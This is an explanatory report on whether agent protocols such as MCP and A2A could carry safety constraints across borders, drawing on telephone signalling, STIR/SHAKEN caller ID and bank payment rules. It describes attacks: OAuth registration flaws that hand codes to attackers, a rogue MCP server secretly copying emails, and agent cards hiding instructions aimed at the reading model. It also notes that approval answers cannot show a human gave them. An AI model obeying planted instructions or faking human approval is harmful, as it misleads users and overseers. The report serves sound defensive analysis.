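# Whether international interconnection standards can carry safety constraints for AI agents

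## Interconnection standards, agent protocols and the safety constraints in question

An interconnection standard is a technical specification that lets separately run networks or systems exchange traffic. Telephone companies use such standards to connect calls, banks use them to send payment instructions, and the internet consists of many thousands of separate networks that follow the same few standards. The parties must agree on what a message looks like and what each side does when one arrives, but they don't need to share an owner or a government.

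Some of these standards not only set formats but also require members to prove their identity, pass on records of who is responsible, or cut off offenders. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by calling tools, services or other agents, with little step-by-step human direction. They now exchange requests under their own standards. It is an open question whether those standards could carry safety constraints in a similar way between countries that do not trust each other. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) see standardised agent traffic as an opportunity for attribution, oversight and certification. They also warn that security was put off in the early internet, with consequences that lasted decades.

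An international phone call shows the basic arrangement. When someone in Nairobi dials a number in Berlin, the Kenyan network reads the country code, picks a carrier that can reach Germany, and sends a signalling message before any speech. The message contains the number dialled and usually the caller's number. The German network finds the phone, rings it, and reports back when somebody answers. Neither company can look inside the other's equipment, so the German side takes the caller's number on trust unless the standard gives it a way to check.

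A cross-border bank transfer works through messages too. A Brazilian importer's bank sends an instruction that names the payer, the supplier in Poland and the amount. If the two banks hold no accounts with each other, a third bank that deals with both, called a correspondent, passes the payment along. Each bank adjusts balances in its own books based on the message. Any bank in the chain can refuse an instruction that lacks the payer's name.

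### Who writes the standards, and what makes them bind

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. It assigns country codes and publishes telephone standards, which are voluntary until a country adopts them in law. Industry does most of the detailed work on mobile networks. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a group of regional and national standards organisations, writes the technical specifications. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, supplies model roaming contracts and shared rules on fraud and security.

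The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, has no members. According to Bucknall and colleagues, any individual may join a working group, governments have no formal role, and the chairs look for "rough consensus", often by asking participants to hum. Many participants work for large technology companies, which is one reason critics doubt how open the IETF is in practice.

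In banking, more than 11,000 institutions exchange payment messages over Swift, a cooperative under Belgian law owned by its member banks. Swift itself moves no money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that the G7 set up in 1989, sets anti-money-laundering rules but does not write message formats. Its rules include what information about the payer must accompany a payment, and it publicly lists countries that fall short.

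Almost none of these documents are binding when they are published. A bank has to collect the payer's name because its own country has made the FATF rule law. A mobile operator follows a GSMA procedure because its roaming contracts require it. A network can also refuse to connect with a partner that ignores the specification, and it needs no authority beyond control of its own equipment to do so.

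The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, involved all of these pressures. The IETF published the standard in 2000, but as Bucknall and colleagues recount, for years it was used mainly for financial transactions, where payment-card industry rules required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still defaulted to the unencrypted version. The rest switched because the US government ordered all federal sites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, browsers started to warn users away from unencrypted pages, and a service called Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates cheap and easy to get.

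Standards with official backing but without users have a poor record. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization and the ITU's committee for telephone and telegraph standards developed OSI, a set of protocols meant to replace the internet's, with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM. OSI was complex and hard to implement, and universities were already using the internet's protocols. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were themselves coordinating their work by email over the internet. Government mandates to use OSI faded. This precedent is a challenge for anyone who hopes to add safety constraints to agent traffic through a formal treaty body.

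### What MCP and A2A do

Agent protocols are interconnection standards that cover how AI agents call tools or hand tasks to each other. The two dominant protocols in late 2026 are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation.

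MCP connects an agent to tools and data sources. If a user asks an assistant for material about otters, the assistant's software (the client) sends a request to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) example, the request specifies the operation (a tool call), the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters"), the protocol version and the client's name for itself ("my-app"). The server runs the search and returns the results, which the model then reads. Before the July 2026 revision, the client and server had to open a session first. Now each request can be sent without a session and names the operation and tool in its headers, so a gateway (a system that passes traffic between two networks) can route or block it without reading the body.

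A2A connects one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route. The planning agent first fetches the other agent's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a message asking for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The second agent opens a task with an identifier and reports its state: submitted, working, perhaps waiting for more input, and finally completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It returns the finished route as an "artifact", but does not disclose which model it uses, what tools it called or how it planned the work. A2A's designers chose this opacity so that companies could cooperate without exposing their systems.

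Both protocols already include limited grounds for refusing a connection, and so far these concern format. An A2A client that supports only version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that offers only version 1.0, and an MCP server rejects a request whose headers don't match its body.

Use of MCP has grown very fast. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), whose adoption tracker dates from 15 November 2026, puts downloads of the Python and TypeScript developer kits at about 656 million over 30 days. It also counts 64,935 servers in the official registry, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. Neither figure measures the number of users. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, and Python downloads fell by 30 per cent between August and September before recovering most of the loss in October, which looks more like a change in automated downloads than developers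 leaving and returning. The registry figure probably exaggerates growth as well. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, when the registry listed only a few thousand, so many later entries may be servers that already existed.

There is no comparable measure of traffic for A2A. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) repeated the figure in August. Support can range from lending a logo to shipping a product, so the named deployments are more informative. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant Celia and the agents inside apps, Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to phone assistants, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon can all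 run A2A agents.

### Five constraints

For a protocol, a safety constraint is a requirement that an agent be identifiable, leave a record, stay within set limits, obtain human approval or be stoppable. An example from the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) illustrates these requirements. A conference visitor in Shenzhen asks a chatbot for restaurants, chooses one, and has the chatbot reserve a table through a booking company's agent.

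Identity means the booking agent can establish which agent is calling, who operates it and for whom it acts. A record lets someone reconstruct afterwards who authorised the reservation. It includes the delegation chain, the sequence of grants that passed the visitor's authority to the chatbot and then to the booking agent. Limits restrict what the chatbot may do with its authority. For example, it may pay a deposit up to a certain sum for one evening, but may not give the visitor's card details to anyone else. Human approval means the payment waits until the visitor agrees to it. Stopping covers halting the agent itself and getting others to refuse it, typically by revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires.

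The five offer a way to find out who is answerable when an agent does something wrong and to contain the damage, roughly as comparable rules do in telephony and banking. None of them makes a model honest or competent, so an agent that meets all five can still book the wrong restaurant.

### What a receiving system can check

The relying party is the system that receives a message and must decide whether to trust it. It can examine what it receives and compare it with lists, keys and past messages. It cannot examine what happens inside another organisation's systems, and how much it can check differs for each constraint.

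| Constraint | What the relying party can check | What stays inside the operator's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether a signature matches a known key | Which model and which instructions run under that name |
| Record | Whether the message carries a task or trace identifier | Whether the logs are complete, unaltered and still there |
| Limits | Whether the credential covers this action | Whether the agent respects a total spread over many recipients |
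| Human approval | Whether an approval is attached, and whose key signed it | Whether a person read the question |
| Stopping | Whether the issuer has revoked the credential | Whether the agent has halted or carries on elsewhere |

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server ask for human approval before it acts. A server that receives a request to delete files can first return a question, such as the project's own example, "Delete 3 files?" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client then sends the original call again with the answer attached. The answer does not show whether a person clicked a button or the client's software filled in the reply.

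The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires the host, the application in which the agent runs, to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Many developers have not added adequate safeguards themselves. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, reported that many implementations lacked authentication and that many kept minimal logs or none. The July revision of the specification tightened the authorisation rules, but developers must still implement them. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not."

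A server can follow a protocol correctly and still harm its users. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, which its publisher kept harmless through 15 versions. A later version secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. A client could have confirmed that it was talking to the same server as before, and that the server's replies followed the protocol, without detecting the copying.

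A standard can cover more of an operator's internal practices through attestations, which are statements in which a party vouches for something. An operator might sign a statement that it keeps logs for a year, or an auditor might sign one that it has inspected the operator's shutdown procedure. The relying party can check the signature, but it must decide separately whether to believe the signer. Ghumare (2026) draws the same distinction for A2A's signed agent cards in the second part of the guide, noting that the signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work.

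### Why borders matter

If a relying party suffers a fraud within one country, a court can order the other operator to open its records, and a regulator can fine that operator or revoke its licence. These remedies are weaker across borders. A German court's order does not directly bind an operator in Vietnam, and no world regulator licenses telephone companies, banks or the firms that run agents. There is also no common trust anchor, an authority whose signing key everyone accepts as the starting point for checking identities. If the Vietnamese operator's certificate comes from an authority that the German side does not recognise, the signature may be mathematically valid without establishing who sent the message.

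Telephony and banking get around this largely through chains of contracts between neighbouring operators, such as roaming agreements and correspondent accounts. Agents may have no such chain. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025), in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, distinguish two ways in which a travel company's agent could deal with an airline's. In the first, the travel company has its own business relationship with the airline and connects under a company account. In the second, the traveller has the account and grants the travel company's agent access to it, so the two companies may never have dealt with each other. The second arrangement is convenient, but it leaves the companies with no contract to enforce against each other.

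Agreement on message formats does not supply the missing rules. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical interoperability, the connection of systems, from regulatory interoperability, the deliberate overlap of countries' rules. Their survey, which runs to October 2025, found that the EU's AI Act requires documentation and monitoring for high-risk AI systems, while no US federal law applied to language models or agents. MCP and A2A provide technical interoperability. Huawei's adoption of A2A shows that a format of American origin can take hold in China, but the deployments just mentioned connect Chinese companies with each other, so they tell us little about traffic between rival countries.

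### Where the comparison is weak

Exclusion is a much weaker penalty for the operator of an A2A agent than for a bank or a telephone carrier. A bank needs a licence, capital and years of preparation, and a carrier that loses its connections loses its business. An A2A agent needs a web address, a card file and, in the simplest sample code, a few dozen lines of programming, so the operator of a banned agent can register another domain and return the same afternoon under a new name.

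The analogy works better if it matches agents with callers and bank customers, and the operators of agents with carriers and banks. Callers are also numerous and hard to vet, so telephony holds carriers responsible for them. This suggests that constraints should attach to operators wherever possible. That works for large cloud platforms, which have known addresses, legal departments and customers they could lose. But neither protocol limits the role of operator to such firms. Anyone with a rented server and a downloadable model can operate an agent without a licence from a regulator.

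Another difference is that a phone network carries speech without acting on it, whereas an agent reads the messages it receives and may follow instructions in them. Ghumare describes agent cards whose skill descriptions contain hidden instructions aimed at the model that reads them. Checking the sender's identity does not help much if the attacker is the properly identified sender.

Agent protocols also change quickly. When Swift moved cross-border payments to a new message format, banks had from March 2023 to November 2025 to switch, with both formats running side by side. A2A, by contrast, went from first release to version 1.0 in eleven months, and version 1.0 broke every program that could read only the previous version. MCP dropped its session mechanism within two years of launch, though its maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.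 Bucknall and colleagues point out that human susceptibility to scams stays fairly constant, while developers update the models behind agents every few months. Each update may fix or introduce a weakness, so an inspection may not describe the agent operating under the same name three months later.

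## Proving who is calling across a border

Telephone networks in different countries coordinate through Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which dates from around 1980. Networks use SS7 messages to locate phones, set up calls, deliver texts and let subscribers roam on foreign networks. Its designers built it for a small group of national telephone monopolies that knew one another, and they included no way to check who had sent a message. By default, a network answers any connected operator's request about a subscriber.

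Hundreds of mobile operators now have access to the shared network, along with companies that handle texts and transit traffic for them. Some operators have rented out network addresses to third parties, whose messages then look like the operator's own. Surveillance firms have used such access to locate phones in other countries, and criminals have used it to intercept texts. In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had emptied customers' bank accounts after diverting the texts that carried one-time codes. The requests to divert the texts had come through a foreign operator's network.

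Operators can't refuse all foreign requests, because roaming depends on them. When a German subscriber lands in Nairobi, the Kenyan network has to tell her home network where to send her calls. The GSMA's filtering guidelines therefore sort messages by who could have a reason to send them. Some make sense only inside one network, so a firewall can drop them at the border. Others should come only from the subscriber's home network, so the firewall checks that the sender is that network. Messages that any foreign network may send about a visitor are the hardest to judge, because the firewall has to estimate whether a phone that was in Munich an hour ago could now be in Nairobi.

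An operator can introduce filtering without waiting for its partners, and large operators in Europe and North America commonly run firewalls that do this. But the GSMA shares its detailed guidelines only with members, and outsiders can't tell how strictly each operator applies them. Ofcom, the British regulator, concluded in April 2025 that voluntary industry rules had not stopped the misuse of rented addresses, and banned the leasing of British ones.

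The ITU has tried to supply the missing identity check. Its 2020 recommendation, Q.3057, describes how operators could hold certificates and sign their signalling messages. Q.3062 and Q.3063 add detailed procedures, with Q.3063 covering caller numbers. All three are voluntary, and there is little public evidence that operators use them for live international traffic. An operator that signs its messages gains nothing until its partners check the signatures. The 5G specifications include authentication of the partner network, but operators keep SS7 running for older phones and for partners with older networks.

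### How a US carrier signs a call

Signing has gone much further for caller ID in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telephone companies to use a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. An IETF working group wrote the protocols (STIR), and two industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, specified how carriers should apply them (SHAKEN). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of rules proposed in May, explains how the scheme works and where it fails.

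When a dentist's office in Ohio calls a patient, the dentist's carrier writes a short token containing the calling number, the carrier's identity and a letter grade. The carrier signs the token with its private key and places it in the message that sets up the call, along with the web address of its certificate. The patient's carrier fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key in it to verify the signature. It can then pass the result to the software that blocks or labels suspicious calls.

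The letter grade is an attestation by the signing carrier about its own customer:

- A means that the carrier put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- B means that the carrier put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number.
- C means that the carrier can vouch for neither. It typically comes from a gateway that received the call from abroad.

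The scheme depends on one national trust anchor. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules. A company, iconectiv, administers them and approves the certification authorities, which numbered 11 in April 2026. To obtain a certificate, a carrier must have filed a revenue form with the FCC, hold a company number, and appear in the FCC's database of robocall plans. The FCC complains that none of these requirements establishes whether the applicant is a legitimate business. STI-GA defends industry control in its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), arguing that the board can change course quickly.

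### A foreign call through a US gateway

Suppose a US bank employs a call centre in Manila. The staff may display the bank's main US number, because the FCC allows a business to show a number other than the one it calls from. If the centre uses a Philippine carrier with no US certificate, the call reaches the American gateway carrier unsigned. Because the call displays a US number, the gateway must sign it before passing it on over an internet-based link. The gateway has no relationship with the caller, so it signs with a C-level attestation.

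A fraudster in Manila who displays the same bank's number gets the same C. The Philippine carrier may know which of the two callers is its corporate customer, but that information doesn't reach the receiving carrier, which learns only which US company let the call in. Investigators can use that as a starting point for tracing the call, and the FCC considers a C better than no signature. If the caller displays a Philippine number instead, the gateway's duty to sign doesn't apply.

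The call can lose even its C attestation on its way across the United States. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based links, and the older circuits, many of which use SS7, do not carry the token, so one old link between the gateway and the customer is enough to remove it. A later carrier may sign the call again, but only with a C. Domestic calls lose their tokens the same way, so a dentist's call can lose its A. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately route calls over old links to remove the signatures. The FCC has proposed to forbid carriers from choosing such a route when they have an alternative.

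The obvious fix is for countries to accept each other's signatures. ATIS (2025) reported that the STI-GA had approved the development and testing of automated authentication between the United States and Canada, with other countries to follow. It expected the changes at the start of 2026, after "a years-long effort". The two countries share a numbering plan, a language and a lot of traffic, and their regulators work well together, so countries with less in common will probably need longer. Meanwhile, the FCC (2025) has proposed the cruder remedy of telling people when a call comes from abroad.

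### How many calls arrive signed

The share of US calls that still had a signature on arrival fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025, according to figures the FCC takes from TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* put the share at 44.4 per cent, a partial recovery. More than half of calls still arrived without a signature, about five years after carriers began to deploy the system. TransNexus attributes the missing signatures to older links along the route.

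According to TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services, 85 per cent of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. Large carriers mostly connect to each other over internet-based links, and their calls often pass directly between them.

The FCC's notice includes several measurements for robocalls, the automated calls the scheme was meant to reduce. The measurements come from industry filings, and each covers a different set of calls.

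| Calls examined | Share with a signature of the stated grade | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Robocalls from the carriers that sign the most robocalls | 93.4% had an A | Numeracle |
| Illegal calls | 48% had an A | Numeracle |
| 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half had an A or B | American Bankers Association |
| Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | About 8% had an A at certain top carriers, 57% at the rest | TNS |

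The 93.4 per cent figure describes the worst signers, not the share of all robocalls that have an A. Numeracle sells identity checks for callers, so it has an interest in showing that the present checks are weak. But the bankers sell no such product, and their sample also suggests that the checks are weak.

A signature helps a receiving carrier sort calls only if bad calls have it less often than good ones. In one sample, 48 per cent of illegal calls had the highest grade, A, while in another about 40 per cent of all calls arrived with any grade. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but they give no sign that calls graded A are safer.

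### Knowing a caller and trusting it

Most of these signatures were technically valid, with a genuine certificate and an unaltered token, but the carrier's statement about its customer was wrong. In the best-known case, the signatures were all valid, but the FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used faked caller ID and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

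Originating carriers have a reason to be generous with the attestation grade, because the callers are their paying customers. Numeracle argued to the FCC that these carriers earn money from the volume of traffic and have little to gain from refusing any of it.

A correctly assigned A can also mislead. A fraudster who sets up a company and rents a number in its name may display that number, and a careful carrier would sign the call with an A. The grade covers only the right to use the number, not the purpose of the call, which no carrier could attest to in advance.

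The signatures are still useful because they connect bad calls to a particular carrier. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had examined, and 45 carriers for 90 per cent. The FCC's database listed 10,872 companies at the time of its notice, so the problem carriers are few and apparently known, but other carriers still accept their traffic. For agents, this suggests that identity is useful mainly because it lets a relying party decide how to treat a request based on how earlier requests under the same name turned out. That works only if the name is costly to replace, which a domain name is not.

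### How an agent logs in

MCP takes its login procedure from OAuth, the standard that lets one website or app use a person's account at another without receiving the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps, which would apply if, for example, a user wanted her assistant to read files in an online project tracker.

1. The assistant's client sends a request without credentials. The tracker's MCP server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, which is the system that grants access.
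2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the user's browser there.
3. The user logs in and approves the access, for example to read files but not to change them.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code to the client's callback address, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that it was issued for this server, and must reject any other.

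The token shows the tracker that an account's owner approved a particular client. It doesn't identify which model is running or which copy of the assistant sent the request. The token works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires. MCP also makes the whole procedure optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine are supposed to get their credentials from their environment instead.

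In A2A, the signature on an agent card covers only the agent that receives the call. The calling agent identifies itself through a login method the card specifies, often OAuth, and must obtain the credentials outside the protocol. In telephone terms, a signed card is closer to a verified directory entry than to caller ID. Signing is optional here too, and A2A doesn't specify any authority whose keys a client should accept.

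### Flaws in client registration

The second step of the MCP login, in which the client identifies itself, has caused the most trouble. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an app with each service by hand. That doesn't suit MCP, where any client may connect to a server it has never used before. MCP therefore adopted dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself and receive an identifier automatically. Bucknall and colleagues report that dynamic registration required expertise that many server developers lacked.

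For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 40.55 per cent offered their tools without any authentication, 29 per cent relied on fixed keys and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records open to anyone who connected.

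The team then tested 119 servers that used OAuth with dynamic registration and found at least one flaw in each. In 115, the registration itself was flawed. Nearly all of those accepted any callback address from an anonymous registrant. An attacker could register a client with their own callback address and trick a user into approving it, and the authorisation server would then send the one-time code to the attacker. In several cases this was enough to take over an account. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors and received nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

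The 96.6 per cent is a share of the 119 servers, which make up only about 1.5 per cent of live MCP servers. The selection probably made them look worse than average. The researchers began with 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, but corporate access controls forced them to drop 316, which were presumably among the better protected. Weak OAuth installations also occur outside agent systems. Another common flaw, found on 68.1 per cent of the 119, let a client skip a safeguard against stolen codes. An older survey that Zhou and colleagues cite found that the same attack worked against 43 per cent of the OAuth providers that supported the safeguard.

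MCP's maintainers began moving away from dynamic registration before the study appeared. In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a recommended alternative, and the July 2026 revision, two months after the study, deprecates dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the new method, in which a client's identifier is the web address of a file listing the client's name and permitted callback addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file and refuses any callback address that isn't in it. An attacker can no longer attach his own address to somebody else's client without changing a file on somebody else's website.

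He can still publish a file on his own website and give his client a reassuring name, which the user sees on the approval page. Clients that run on a laptop or phone are also a weakness. They can't reliably keep a secret, so the client in the specification's example presents none. Its callback address points to the user's machine, where another program might be listening. In these cases the authorisation server can't fully check the name a client gives.

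Dynamic registration also remains available for older authorisation servers, so the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found will persist until owners fix or replace those servers. Security added late tends to spread slowly, as it did with HTTPS.

### Identity for a running copy

An OAuth client identifier usually names a product. Thousands of copies of that product may be running at once, and any of them may start further agents to do part of the work. If one copy goes wrong, a service that knows only the product's name must block all of them or none. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth working group and a newer one, WIMSE, discussed this distinction between a piece of software and one instance of it. WIMSE deals with identity for running software that spans several systems.

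Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists what an agent's identity would need when an agent of one organisation calls on another. The sender should prove that it holds a private key, so that a thief cannot use a copied credential. The relying party should be able to check everything from what it has received and stored, without contacting the sender's home organisation for each request. Agents may send many requests a second, and a check that depends on a distant server fails whenever that server does. Reece finds that no widely deployed mechanism does all this across organisations when authority passes through several agents. The text is an individual draft submitted to the WIMSE working group, which has not adopted it, and it proposes requirements but no solution.

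Companies have released identity tools without waiting for the IETF. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and development activity as of 19 November 2026 and found identity and delegation to be the least settled parts of the field. The most downloaded identity tool was Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which shows a website which agent is making a request, but not whom the agent acts for or what that person allowed. Edwards runs two digital identity firms and may benefit if people see the question as open, but Web Bot Auth's narrow scope follows from its design.

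### Whose trust anchor?

Suppose a hotel in Kraków receives a booking request from an agent run by an Indonesian travel company it has never heard of. Reece separates the problem of getting the company's key from the harder problem of showing that the key belongs to the real company. Companies can solve the first by publishing their keys where anyone can look them up. For the second, someone has to link the key to the company in the first place, and no protocol can remove that need.

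The web already has a way to prove identity across borders. The certificate behind an HTTPS address shows that its holder controls a domain name, and browsers almost everywhere accept the same set of certificate authorities. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a new registration method that builds on this, and the proposal that introduced it says trust "flows from the client's domain". The hotel could use this method today without a new treaty or register. But it would learn only that the request came from whoever controls a certain domain, who may be an established travel company or somebody who registered the name that morning. The makers of the main browsers and operating systems, most of them American, also decide which certificate authorities to accept. A government that distrusts the United States may not want its companies' agents to depend on that list.

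A national register could connect keys to companies with a legal address, as STIR/SHAKEN does for American carriers. The Polish hotel would then rely on Indonesian officials to have checked the company properly. If they were careless or corrupt, the hotel could receive a valid signature on a false statement, much as happened with Lingo's A-level attestation. Anyone outside China who relies on its agent identity codes faces the same problem. Twenty countries that recognise each other's registers in pairs would also need 190 agreements, and the STIR/SHAKEN agreement between the United States and Canada alone took years. A shared list of accepted registers would need far fewer agreements, but someone would have to run it and decide which registers to include.

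Reece points to a way for a hotel to keep relying on its first check of a travel company's identity. Once the hotel has verified the company, perhaps through a contract or a phone call, it can store the company's key. When the company changes keys, it signs the new one with the old one, so the hotel can verify the new key without repeating the first check. This suits businesses that deal with each other regularly, but it helps much less with the one-off encounters that agents are supposed to make easy.

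A relying party can also demand stronger proof of identity as the stakes rise. A domain name is probably enough for a table reservation that costs nothing to cancel. For a large payment, the hotel might insist that a registered company or a bank vouch for the agent. Foreign agents could then handle many tasks under the web's existing trust anchors, and the dispute over national registers would matter mostly for transactions where someone could lose a lot of money. This seems more realistic than a single worldwide authority for agents, which rival governments would struggle to agree on and would give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

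### The privacy objection

Identifiers that help hold agents accountable could also expose the people who use those agents. Flanagan worries that separate services could link one person's activities. An airline's website may record that somebody looked at flights, but a traveler's agent might reveal that she needs a seat suited to a medical condition, has a limited budget, and must arrive in time for a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. If her agent shows the same identifier to the airline, a clinic and a recruitment site, anyone who obtains their records can link them.

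Flanagan partly answers her own objection. A service often needs to know that an agent has authority for an action, but it doesn't always need the name of the person who gave that authority. The airline needs a valid payment and the passenger's details, but it doesn't need to know who else her agent has dealt with. An issuer can also give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that the services can't match their records but the issuer still can. Reece's case for local checking is also relevant, because if every relying party had to ask the agent's home organisation for confirmation, that organisation would learn where and when each agent acts.

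STIR/SHAKEN is a useful precedent because its token identifies the carrier but not the customer. The person called sees a number, and investigators who want a name must ask the carrier. A similar arrangement for agents would have every request identify a responsible operator, which would withhold the user's identity unless someone had legal grounds to demand it. But such an arrangement faces pressure to disclose more. A 2025 FCC proposal would require carriers to show a verified caller name whenever they tell a customer that a number is probably genuine.

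The arrangement is also weakest across borders. If the operator is in Jakarta and the injured hotel is in Kraków, a Polish court can't easily make the operator reveal the user, so the hotel may reasonably ask for the user's name in advance. But a dissident who uses a foreign agent is safer if her own government can't get her name from the operator, so the same identifier can't satisfy both her and the hotel. Operators could ask for more identification where the possible loss is large and leave ordinary browsing and reading anonymous, which would at least limit the conflict to cases where someone has a legal claim.

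## Records of responsibility that travel with the message

Banks have to name their customers in cross-border payments, whereas telephone carriers vouch for theirs without naming them. Under the FATF's Recommendation 16, a cross-border payment must carry the payer's name, account number and address (or a substitute such as a national identity number), along with the payee's name and account number. The payer's bank must verify its own customer's details. Every bank later in the chain must pass the information on, look for payments that lack it, and have a policy for when to refuse them. For payments below 1,000 dollars or euros, countries may waive the address and verification requirements.

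The FATF issued the first version in October 2001 as part of its response to terrorist financing. That version covered only the payer, and the FATF added the payee in 2012.

### One payment through two correspondents

Suppose a company in São Paulo owes 40,000 dollars to a machine maker in Gdańsk. The company's Brazilian bank keeps its dollars at one New York bank, and the machine maker's Polish bank keeps its dollars at another. The Brazilian bank sends an instruction to its New York bank, which debits the Brazilian bank's account and pays the second New York bank through an American clearing system. The second New York bank credits the Polish bank's account and forwards the instruction to that bank, which credits the machine maker.

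The table lists the main contents of the instruction with their field numbers in MT 103, the customer payment message that banks used on Swift for decades.

| Content | Field in MT 103 | What happens to it on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sending and receiving bank | Header | Changes with every leg |
| Date, currency and amount | 32A | The amount may shrink as correspondents deduct fees |
| Payer's name, address and account | 50K | Must stay the same |
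| Payer's bank | 52A | Must stay the same once entered |
| Payee's bank | 57A | Stays until the message reaches that bank |
| Payee's name and account | 59 | Must stay the same |
| Reason for payment, such as an invoice number | 70 | Should stay the same |

Both New York banks compare the names with the US sanctions lists before moving the money. Software does the first comparison, and staff review possible matches. Because the names arrive with the instruction, a correspondent that has never dealt with either company can still stop the payment.

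### Payments that hid the customer

The Brazilian bank could also have sent the full instruction straight to Gdańsk and separately asked the New York banks to move the money. Bankers call the second message a cover payment. This method is quicker because the Polish bank hears of the payment at once, and fewer banks take a fee from the amount. But banks sent the cover as an MT 202, a message meant for transfers between banks, which had no fields for customers. The New York banks saw 40,000 dollars move from a Brazilian bank to a Polish one, with a reference number for a payment they knew nothing about.

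Cover payments were legal and common, and most were not used to hide anything. But some banks used them to get payments for sanctioned customers past the American filters, and some also deleted or replaced names in the messages. In January 2009 Lloyds TSB agreed to forfeit 350 million dollars because its staff had removed Iranian and Sudanese names from payment messages. Credit Suisse agreed to forfeit 536 million dollars that December for similar conduct, mostly on behalf of Iranian customers. The largest case ended in June 2014, when BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay almost nine billion dollars for moving money through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients between 2004 and 2012.

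All three were established, properly identified members of the network, so a better identity check would not have stopped them. They left the amounts alone because a wrong amount costs one of the banks money and somebody soon complains. A missing name harmed nobody in the chain, so only a government outside it had a reason to object.

### What the 2009 message could fix

In November 2009 Swift introduced a new message, MT 202 COV, for cover payments that are part of a customer's transfer. The sending bank must copy the payer and payee from the main instruction into it, and Swift's network rejects the message if those fields are empty. The New York banks could now screen the customers in a cover payment as they would in any other payment.

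A bank that wants to hide its customer can still send a plain MT 202, which looks to the correspondent the same as a bank moving its own money. The bank can also enter a false name, and the correspondent cannot detect this because it never receives the main instruction. BNP Paribas's violations continued for more than two years after the new message came into use.

The new message made concealment harder to excuse. Before 2009, a bank that left the customer out of a cover payment was using the format as designed. After that, the omission broke a rule, and an investigator who obtained both messages could show this by comparing them. The fines probably did more than the format to change banks' behaviour, but prosecutors have an easier case when the format has a field for the missing name.

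### Structured data and false alarms

Even an honest bank could send poor information in the old format. An MT 103 message typically had four lines of 35 characters for the payer's name and address, with nothing to mark where the name ended or which word was the town. Screening software therefore had trouble distinguishing a customer in Havana from one on Havana Street in Denver.

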